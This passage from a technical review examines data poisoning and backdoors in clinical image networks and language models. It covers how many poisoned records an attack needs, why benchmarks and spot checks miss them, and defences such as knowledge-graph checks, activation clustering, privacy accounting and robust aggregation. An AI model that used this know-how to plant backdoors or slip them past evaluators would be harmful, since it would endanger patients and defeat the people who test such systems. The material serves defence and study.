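Here r is a fixed step size, p is the model's predicted probability of pneumothorax, y is the label (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for no finding) and x is the pixel's brightness. Ordinary images add nothing to the sum because their x is 0. A poisoned image has x = 1 and y = 0, and p starts out high because the image shows a collapsed lung, so w falls. After enough poisoned images, w is so far below zero that the mark alone outweighs the visible signs of disease.

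In this model, adding clean images to the training data does not dilute the attack, because batches without a poisoned image leave w unchanged. Doubling the data set with clean images halves the poisoned share, but the total change in w stays about the same. Real networks, however, use the same weights for the mark and the anatomy, so clean images can gradually erase a backdoor.

Ordinary tests miss the fault for a similar reason. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, separates two measures:

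clean accuracy = correct answers on ordinary inputs ÷ all ordinary inputs

attack success rate = triggered inputs that set off the backdoor ÷ all triggered inputs

A hospital that checks a new model on 10,000 of its own X-rays measures clean accuracy. None of those images has the white mark, so the model multiplies w by 0 every time and scores almost the same as a clean model would. The hospital would need to know the trigger to measure the attack success rate.

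### Backdoors in medical images

*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes backdoors in networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. The experiment used four triggers and placed one in a random corner of the image, which is harder for a network to learn than a single trigger in a fixed place. About 85% of triggered images still changed the network's answer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 5 percentage points. A developer with a clean version of the model might notice a loss of that size, but a hospital that buys only the finished model has nothing to compare it with.

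An attacker may need to poison only a few images when developers adapt a large pretrained model with little data. *BAPLe++* (2026) tests backdoors in that setting on six collections of chest X-rays and tissue slides, with 32 training images per class and 5% of them poisoned, or about three poisoned images in a two-class task. The trigger combines a small patch in the bottom-left corner with faint noise that changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels.

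In the X-ray example above, a radiologist who reread the poisoned images would see that the labels were wrong. *SoK* also describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger but keeps the correct label, so rereading the images would reveal no labeling errors.

### The number of documents a backdoor needs

If the simple model is a good guide, the number of poisoned records matters much more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor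 would make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens (pieces of words) and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or about 420,000 of 260 billion. The attack had about the same effect on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest.

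The team's fine-tuning experiment is closer to clinical practice, because a hospital or vendor is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the poisoned model did about as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks.

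These results apply only partly to clinical models. Writing gibberish on cue is a much simpler fault than overlooking early cancers in one group of patients, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They tested no image models, and the models they trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters. A few hundred poisoned examples is a reasonable planning figure for anyone who fine-tunes a clinical language model on outside data, and a plausible guess for image networks trained on millions of scans.

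In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data rose. But when the total amount of data stays fixed, a larger share also means a larger number of poisoned examples, so this kind of test cannot show whether the share or the number caused the increase.

### Medical misinformation in training text

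Poisoning also works without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University planted false medical claims in the text that language models learn from. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes the attack as a simulation in which the team altered copies of a public data set and trained their own models on them.

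The data set was the Pile, a large text collection that developers often use. According to TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared in the Pile more than 14 million times. The team used GPT-3.5 to write false articles. When these replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a field, the models gave more false answers on the chosen topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

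The team then tested a smaller amount of misinformation. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. Carew, a physician who reviewed the paper, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a hundred. That is modest evidence for an effect at the smallest amount tested, and Carew adds that the team used only one training data set. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers at the 0.001% level contained incorrect information. This figure is a share of answers rather than an increase, and it may come from a different test than the 4.8%.

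Five standard medical benchmarks failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. One likely reason is that such benchmarks mostly use exam questions with fixed answers, and a model can choose the right answer but still write false statements in its own words. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples scored about the same as clean versions on three medical question sets.

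Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They scaled the number of articles with the size of the training text, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number need not grow. The difference probably comes from the kind of attack. A backdoor relies on a secret trigger phrase that no clean document contains, so nothing in the clean text contradicts it. But a false claim about vaccines competes with true statements on the subject, and a larger collection contains more of those.

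### The knowledge-graph check

Instruction tuning and better prompts did not repair the poisoned models, so the New York team checked the answers instead. Their program picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and compares the stated relationships with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted links between items such as drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the team's own hospital, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. The program works with any language model, runs on ordinary computers, and does not depend on how the false claim got into the model.

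The catch rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a program that flagged every answer would have a catch rate of 100%. The check also depends on a complete and current graph. Otherwise, it might flag a correct answer about a new treatment. It also has nothing to check against when advice is wrong only for a particular patient.

A further difficulty is that a model's answers to direct questions can differ from how it acts on the same fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained pairs of language models on the same text, except that one model in each pair read 1,000 statements giving a false capital for each chosen country. Each model then played a game in which it answered yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule used its answers to choose one of eight cities. When asked directly, the poisoned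 models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their truthful counterparts.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. At a lower dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. The equivalent in a clinical model would be answering questions about a drug's risks correctly but choosing a treatment that ignores them. The game is very different from medicine, and the training text was unusually repetitive, but the result is a reason to test the decisions a clinical model supports as well as the facts it can state.

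Tian and Rizoiu also show how a benchmark comparison can mislead. After training on false statements about the spleen, a model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 8 points. The score of a second copy, trained on true statements, fell by only 0.2 points less. Most of the drop therefore came from the extra training itself, but a tester who compared the poisoned model only with the original could attribute it to the false statements.

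### Eight scenarios for health care

Abtahi and colleagues tried to work out what such experiments mean for hospitals. They drew on 41 studies from 2019 to 2025 and ran no attacks of their own. Their abstract reports both measurements and estimates under "Results".

| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records needed | 100–500, with success rates typically 60% or more | Laboratory experiments, mostly on general-purpose data |
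| Time until someone notices | Often 6–12 months, and 3–5 years for organ allocation | Expert judgement |
| Institutions affected by one poisoned vendor model | 50–200 | Hypothetical scenario |
| Cost of sending scripted patients to clinics | $20,000–200,000 | Assumed fees for 200–500 recruits |

The 100–500 range is the best-supported part, but less of the evidence comes from medicine than the article's main table suggests. One row lists the application as "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but the experiments behind it used standard language data sets. The row on image networks is based mostly on everyday pictures, with some medical ones. The lower end of the range also depends on the method, since 100 documents were too few when Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch.

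Abtahi and colleagues say that their detection times come from expert judgement, and they call the scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". Measuring the delays would require a set of discovered attacks with known starting dates, which the article doesn't have. Its closing claim that poisoning of clinical AI is inevitable goes further than its evidence.

The scenarios are still useful for finding weak points. In one, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 past transplant records so that a model learns to favour certain centres. Few patients receive transplants and their outcomes take years to appear, so the bias could persist for a long time. In another, an attacker puts a backdoor in a vendor's base model, and hundreds of hospitals inherit it when they adapt the model. This requires the backdoor to survive each hospital's fine-tuning, and Souly and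 colleagues describe the evidence on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive.

Their main example is the lung-cancer scenario, with 250 poisoned images in a million:

250 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00025 = 0.025%

If training goes through the data three to five times, the model processes poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times in total, which Abtahi and colleagues argue is enough to implant the backdoor. A spot check would probably miss the poisoned images. If a share s of the images is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n images includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For 1,000 images, that is about 22%. A reviewer would have to examine about 12,000 images for a 95% chance of drawing even one, and would then have to recognise it.

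A reviewer has better odds if they know where the images came from. In one version of the example, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 images each, and all 250 poisoned images come from one of them. The poisoned images make up 1.25% of that hospital's images, so a sample of about 240 of its images gives the same 95% chance. Sampling 240 images from every hospital would also take 12,000 checks, but it would show which hospital the problem came from.

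### Provenance records and data cleaning

A provenance record lists who supplied each item of training data, when, and what happened to it afterwards. Developers can use it to check data by source and, if one supplier turns out to be corrupt, to remove that supplier's data and retrain. The record cannot show that an item is true. The insiders in Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios are authorised staff, so their poisoned images would have valid records. Building a model in-house does not solve this, because hospital staff can still access the data and the developers usually start from somebody else's model.

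Taking web text from a trusted source gives weak protection against corrupted data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would corrupt about 0.27% of a typical training collection. That is 270 times the smallest share tested in the New York experiment. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the main index of medical research, includes papers on treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

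Data records also don't reveal attacks that bypass the data. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that an attacker can change the training program or adjust the finished model's parameters, and that developers risk this when they download models or pay another company to train them. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a language model's weights, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A developer can guard against later tampering by publishing a fingerprint of the model file, like the image hash proposed for scanners, but this doesn't help if the vendor's original is already corrupt.

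Data cleaning means finding and removing suspicious records before the final training run. Activation clustering, one of the best-known methods, starts with a model trained on the suspect data. The developer feeds it all the images with one label and groups them by the activity they produce inside the network. Images that the model recognises by a corner mark should produce a different pattern from those it recognises by the lung, even when its final answers are the same. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines this method with another that looks for outliers in the same internal data, and tests the combination on medical images. The paper does not claim a new detection principle, and it notes that few ready-made tools exist for hospital security teams.

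Clustering should work best when poisoned images are common. If half the images in a set of one million X-rays are labeled "no finding", 250 poisoned ones make up 0.05% of that group, and ordinary differences between scanners or hospitals could easily hide them. Misinformation without a trigger is even harder to detect, because a false article about vaccines has no unusual mark to find. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the model, whether or not anyone has identified that record as poisoned.

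### Searching a finished model for triggers

Developers can also inspect a model for backdoors after training. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that need full access to the model and a small set of clean data. A typical method finds the smallest change that would make the model give every clean image a particular diagnosis. If a tiny patch is enough for "no finding" while every other diagnosis needs a large one, the model probably has a backdoor.

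This kind of search requires assuming what the trigger looks like. The triggers listed in the survey include subtle changes to the input, imperceptible image patterns, particular words or sentences, and even a writing style. A search for small patches would not find a backdoor that responds to a style. Hospitals often lack full access to commercial models, so in practice the vendor or an independent laboratory would have to run the search.

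If the trigger is a type of patient, a simpler test may be enough. A hospital can measure the model's accuracy separately for each patient group, which will show if it misses cancers in one of them, provided that the group is large enough. The result would not show whether the cause was sabotage or bias, but the hospital would have good reason to withdraw the model either way.

### Disagreement between models

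Abtahi and colleagues propose a system called MEDLEY, which runs several models from different vendors, or old and new versions of one model, on the same cases. A poisoned model should disagree with the others when its backdoor activates. Because good models and good doctors also disagree, the system would first learn a hospital's normal rate of disagreement and then look for changes, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients. The article puts the normal rate between radiologists at 3–5% of cases.

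Abtahi and colleagues say the proposal is unvalidated, and have not assessed its computing cost or how many alerts it would produce. At a hospital with 1,000 scans a day, a 3–5% rate would mean 30 to 50 disagreements. A backdoor that affected a whole group of patients might be noticeable among these after a few months, but one that a fraudster used on two patients a week almost certainly would not.

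The method also relies on the models having different faults. Abtahi and colleagues argue that an attacker who poisons one data set affects only some of the models, but medical image models often share public training data and pretrained networks. If three vendors trained on the same poisoned X-rays, their models could agree on the wrong answer. A hospital would need to know what each vendor trained on before relying on their models' agreement.

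Abtahi and colleagues also favour interpretable models, whose reasoning people can inspect, and models with built-in limits. One example, a program for orthodontists, reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements, so an anatomically impossible result is easy to spot. A wrong but anatomically possible result would still pass. Interpretability alone did not stop the backdoor in *Birds look like cars*, which attacked PIP-Net, a network designed to be interpretable.

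## Mathematical guarantees for privacy and robustness

Laboratory tests cover only the attacks that people have tried. For a few defences, researchers have proved limits that hold against every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about one record, and randomised smoothing limits how much a small change to a scan can affect a model's prediction. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's contribution to a shared model. Each proof depends on assumptions that a hospital would have to check, and some of these methods interfere with each other.

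### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a hospital trains its pneumothorax model twice, once with a particular X-ray in the data and once without it. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that no result be much more likely in one case than in the other. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use this definition:

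Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two data sets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much the two probabilities can differ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

The small number δ allows rare results that break the rule. Abadi and colleagues want it smaller than one divided by the number of records. Even so, a procedure that published its entire training set once in 100,000 runs could satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁵. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that a single pair of ε and δ does not rule out such a catastrophic failure. There is also no agreed threshold for a negligible δ, so an organisation can report a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ.

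The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever the attacker knows, which is a big advantage over k-anonymity. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who has the model file, knows the whole training procedure and controls every other record in the data. But differential privacy does not hide general facts. If a model learns that smokers often have lung cancer, an attacker can still guess that a particular smoker may have it, even if that smoker's record was never in the data.

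### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee changes ordinary training in three places. Each step starts with a random sample of records. The program computes a gradient for each record, a list of numbers showing how that record would adjust the model.

1. The program clips each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
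2. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. It then divides by the sample size and adjusts the model.
3. A routine known as a privacy accountant records how much of the budget the step has used.

Because of clipping, removing one record changes the total by at most C. With σ = 4, the noise added to each number in the list is therefore typically four times larger than the most one record could contribute to it. The other records still add up to a useful signal, which is why models trained on large data sets lose less accuracy than those trained on small ones. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) note in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that clipping alone gives no formal guarantee.

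The accounting matters because training takes thousands of steps and each one reveals a little about the data. Abadi and colleagues considered 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the records, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34, while theirs gave ε ≈ 1.26. Both figures describe the same training, but the second is a tighter bound on its worst-case leakage.

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, found much larger gaps. For one set of models with the same noise, the simplest accounting method gave ε = 8,421 and a refined one gave ε = 10. The models were the same, so a membership attack did equally well in both cases. A vendor's ε is therefore a ceiling on the privacy loss, and a hospital can compare two vendors' figures only if it knows how each was calculated.

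The calculation also has to match the software. Abadi and colleagues assumed that each step picks records independently at random, but their program, like many others, shuffled the records and worked through them in order. Repeated releases also use up the privacy budget. If a vendor retrains on the same records every year at ε = 1, simple addition gives a total of ε = 10 after ten years.

### The limit on membership inference

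The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the results that would make an attacker answer "this record was in the training data". If the record was in the data, the probability of a result in S is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

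At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker can detect at most about 2.7% of the training records when ε = 1, and about 20% when ε = 3. At ε = 8, the bound is 2,981%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit the attacker.

This makes ε = 8 look worse than it usually is. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show that a single pair of ε and δ leaves out most of what the accountant knows. For training with bell-curve noise, the attacker's task is almost the same as deciding which of two bell curves a single number came from. The curves have the same width, and their centres are a distance μ apart. This gives a tighter limit:

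true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ(1.28) is about 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 1 corresponds to μ = 0.27 and ε = 8 to μ = 1.67.

| Privacy budget ε | Simple limit at 1% false positives | Tighter limit for bell-curve noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 5.4% |
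| 8 | None | 26% |

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people against a model trained on an HIV clinic's records, and 100 of them are patients there. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker wrongly names about nine people as patients. With ε = 1, the attacker correctly names two or three, so most of the people named are not patients. With ε = 8, the attacker could correctly name up to 26, and most of the people named would be patients. An ε of 8 still offers some protection, but I would not call it adequate for this clinic.

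Gomez and colleagues found that the tighter limit describes training well when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. It does not apply to a method for which only one pair of ε and δ is known. They also show that ε values can be compared directly only at the same δ. For example, with bell-curve noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is slightly more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

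Vendors can overstate what differential privacy guarantees. NIST's final guidance on the subject, published in March 2025, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy doesn't support that promise, because it only limits how much an attacker's odds improve.

### Patients with several records

Most training programs count each image as one record, but many patients have several images. If a patient has five X-rays in the data, removing them one at a time takes five steps, and each step can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε. Together, the five steps can change it by a factor of up to (e^ε)^5 = e^(5ε), so the patient's privacy budget is 5ε.

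If the vendor advertises ε = 1, this patient has ε = 5. The simple limit at 1% false positives then has no effect, because e⁵ is about 148 and 148 × 1% exceeds 100%. The allowance δ grows by a factor that Jagielski and colleagues give as (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1) for k records, which is about 86 here. The tighter limit rises from 2% to about 16% because μ is five times larger.

Medical datasets normally contain several images per patient. MIMIC-CXR has an average of 3.5 imaging studies per patient, and the patients with the most studies are often the sickest. To guarantee ε = 1 for each patient, a developer can use at most five images per patient and set ε = 0.2 per image, which needs about five times as much noise as ε = 1 per image. Alternatively, the developer can combine all of a patient's gradients and clip the total, so the guarantee applies directly to the patient. Both methods require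 knowing which images belong to the same person. A patient who has X-rays at two hospitals in a federation may be counted as two people, and would then have a privacy budget of 2ε.

### A limit on poisoners

The same reasoning limits an attacker who controls a few training records. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measured an attack by its cost, meaning how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. They proved that an attacker who changes k records can't reduce this cost by more than a factor of e^(kε):

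cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × cost before poisoning

To cut the cost to a hundredth, an attacker must therefore change at least ln(100) / ε records, which is 47 records at ε = 0.1 and 5 at ε = 1. The proof guarantees almost no protection against the 250 poisoned images in Abtahi and colleagues' lung-cancer scenario. To guarantee that 250 images leave the attacker's cost above 37% of its original value, the developer would need ε = 0.004, far below the budgets discussed above. When δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker still, and enough poisoned records might reduce the cost to zero.

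Actual attacks may do less damage than the proof allows. When Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of simple private model, their attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier work that found some protection against certain poisoning attacks but unpromising results against backdoors.

One explanation for the encouraging results, from Jagielski and colleagues, is that standard backdoors rely on poisoned images with very large gradients, which clipping shrinks. These attacks therefore did badly even against models trained with clipping and no noise. An attack designed to work despite clipping did much better, as adaptive attacks had against the image defences of 2018.

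*Truth Serum* (2022) shows that an attacker who poisons a training set with corrupted records can make the model leak more about other people's records. Differential privacy still holds, because its definition covers every possible data set, including a poisoned one. A hospital that pools data with partners it cannot check therefore has a reason to use differential privacy even if it trusts its own staff.

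### Randomised smoothing

Differential privacy adds noise during training, but it does not protect a finished model against an evasion attack. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input instead. The program makes many copies of an X-ray, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer becomes the final answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that for a two-way decision no attacker can change this answer with an alteration smaller than

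R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. The perturbation budget η now limits the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The answer is guaranteed if η is below R.

The proof is based on the model that would be easiest to fool. An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a distance η. Among all models that give the winning answer with probability p on the original cloud, the most vulnerable one divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that model, the winning answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − η/σ). This stays above one half as long as η is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so every other model is also safe within that distance. The proof doesn't depend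 on how the model works, so it covers large networks that other certification methods can't handle.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and the square root of that is 224, so an attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over the image changes each pixel by 0.64 / 224, or about 0.003. This is 0.7 of one grey level out of 255. In Madry and colleagues' tests, the attacker could change every pixel by 8 levels. On an image of this size, that adds up to a total change of about 7, or eleven times the certified radius.

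Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes a variant of randomized smoothing to reduce it. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can also tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius. Adding more noise seems safer for a photograph of a dog than for an X-ray, where the only sign of a small pneumothorax may be a thin line that heavy noise would hide.

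The guarantee has a clear price in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on ordinary images | Radius R | Correct and guaranteed within R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certifying a prediction also takes time. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image. This took 110 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate, which used 100 copies. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The program abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker can force it to abstain with a change slightly smaller than R. In a hospital, an abstention would send the scan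 back to a radiologist, which is safe unless it happens to hundreds of scans at once.

The model must also work on noisy images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes a way to achieve this without retraining the model from scratch, by cleaning each noisy copy before the model processes it. A certificate does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not cover rotations, visible patches or an inserted tumour, because these change the image by far more than R.

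Randomised smoothing grew out of differential privacy, and the first proofs treated an image's pixels much like records in a database. However, adding noise to a new patient's scan doesn't protect the privacy of patients in the training data, and adding noise during training doesn't give a certified radius. A developer who wants both privacy and certified robustness has to accept a loss of accuracy from each.

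### How secure aggregation hides an update

In federated learning, an attack called gradient inversion can reconstruct training records from the updates that hospitals send to the server. Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

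| Hospital | True update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 | +2 | | 11 |
| B | 7 | −5 | | +3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 11, 5 and −4, and the masks cancel when it adds these numbers. A real update contains millions of numbers, each with its own masks. To avoid sending all the masks, each pair of hospitals agrees on one short secret and uses it to generate the same long list of masks.

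Small masks like these would still leak some information, so real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. With 1,000 positions on the clock and masks of 615, 208 and 871, the hospitals would send 827, 263 and 922. Each of these values alone could correspond to any original number, but their sum, 2,012, still wraps around to 12.

If hospital C disconnects before sending its value in the first example, the server has 11 + 5 = 16, which includes 5 of leftover masks. The hospitals therefore share pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the others can help the server remove a missing hospital's masks. But if C's message was only late, the server could take C's masks off the −4 when it arrived and read the true update of 1. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains the solution, which is for each hospital to add a second, private mask. The other hospitals then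 help the server remove either the shared masks of a hospital that dropped out or the private mask of one that stayed, but never both for the same hospital.

The protection fails if too many participants collude. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives the condition for the original protocol as N − D > T, where N is the number of hospitals, D is how many may drop out and T is how many may collude. With ten hospitals and three dropouts, the protocol can withstand up to six colluders. Even then, the sum itself can reveal an update. If A and B share their updates, they can subtract them from the sum of 12 and find that C's was 1. In a federation of two, each hospital can always work out the other's update. To limit what the sum reveals, each hospital can add a little noise to its update, so that the total has enough noise for differential privacy.

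The number of pairs of hospitals grows from 3 with three hospitals to 1,225 with fifty. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later protocol reduces the server's work by having each participant share masks with only some of the others. This matters most for networks of millions of phones, and a group of fifty hospitals could probably manage the original protocol.

### When one hospital sends a false update

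If hospital C, or an intruder on its network, sends 100 instead of 1, the mean of the three updates rises from 4 to 37, while the median, or middle value, rises only from 4 to 7. Taking the median of each number in the update separately is a simple form of robust aggregation, which limits the influence of a corrupted participant.

The median fails once half the participants are corrupt. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that every robust rule has this limit, since it needs more than 2f participants to withstand f corrupted ones. It also proves that some error is unavoidable. The error grows with the differences between honest hospitals, because those differences make a corrupted update harder to distinguish from an honest one. Hospitals differ a lot in their patients and scanners, and a children's hospital may send an honest update that looks like an outlier. If the honest updates are 1, 4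 and 7, the median is 4 regardless of how far the other two are from it.

Secure aggregation protects patients' privacy but directly removes a defence against wrong answers. The server cannot compute the median in the ordinary way, because it would have to put the updates in order and it has only masked values. On the clock with 1,000 positions, hospital C sends 922 when its update is 1, and 21 when its update is 100. The server cannot tell which is the attack, and the median of the masked values is meaningless. It can compute only the mean, which is the number an attacker can move furthest. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that hiding the updates lets an attacker submit any false values, and that the server may have no test data to reveal the damage.

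Differential privacy can weaken robust aggregation too. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives a condition for the median's guarantee (researchers call corrupted participants "Byzantine"). The spread of the honest updates, multiplied by the number of honest participants, must be smaller than the squared length of the average update:

(n − f) × spread < (length of the average update)²

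Suppose two honest hospitals train a model with a million parameters. If each adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to every number in its update, the noise contributes a spread of 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1, so the left side of the condition is at least 2. If clipping limits the length of the average update to 1, the right side is at most 1 and the condition fails. The proof of safety then no longer applies, though an attack would not necessarily succeed.

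### Ways to check updates that nobody can see

Each hospital can send a range proof, a cryptographic proof that its hidden update lies between agreed limits. The server can check the proof without learning the update. With limits of −10 and 10, the server would reject hospital C's 100, but C could still send 10, raising the mean from 4 to 7. The proof limits how far an attacker can move the result, but a carefully made backdoor may need only an update of normal size. The hospitals must also do extra computing for every update and agree on limits that don't exclude honest participants.

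Another approach is to divide the hospitals into groups, so that the server uses secure aggregation within each group and then takes the median of the group averages. Suppose nine hospitals form three groups, with updates of 4, 7 and 1 in the first, 5, 3 and 4 in the second, and 6, 2 and 100 in the third. The group averages are 4, 4 and 36, and the median is 4. *Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020) uses a more elaborate version.

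Grouping weakens both guarantees. Each update is hidden among three instead of nine, so two colluding hospitals could work out the third's update from their group's total. One corrupted hospital spoils its whole group's average. A median over all nine updates could withstand four corrupted hospitals, but two in different groups can control a median over the three group averages. Larger groups protect privacy better but leave fewer averages to compare.

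*Giskard* (2026) also lets hospitals compute the median without revealing their updates, by turning it into a series of counts. For updates of 4, 7 and 100, the server first counts how many are at most 64. Each hospital makes the comparison itself and submits a hidden 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the system reveals only the total. The total is two out of three, so the median is at most 64. The server repeats the count for 32, 16, 8, 4, 6 and 7, and finds that the median is 7. A corrupted hospital can lie each time, but the system accepts only a 0 or a 1, so each lie changes the count by at most one.

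The method needs several rounds of communication for every update, and it must answer the questions separately for each of the model's parameters. *Giskard* spreads this work over small committees of participants. It also adds noise to each count for differential privacy, which makes the median approximate. Noise of about one would hardly matter in a count of 1,000 participants, but it could easily reverse the answer when that depends on whether the count is one hospital or two. A method like this therefore suits large networks much better than a group of three hospitals.

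### Computing on encrypted data and in secure hardware

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A hospital could send an encrypted X-ray to an outside company, which would run its model on the encrypted image and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital could read. In federated learning, a server could add up encrypted updates in the same way. The encryption protects the data from whoever runs the computer, but computing on encrypted numbers is much slower than ordinary computing, especially for comparisons such as those needed to find a median.

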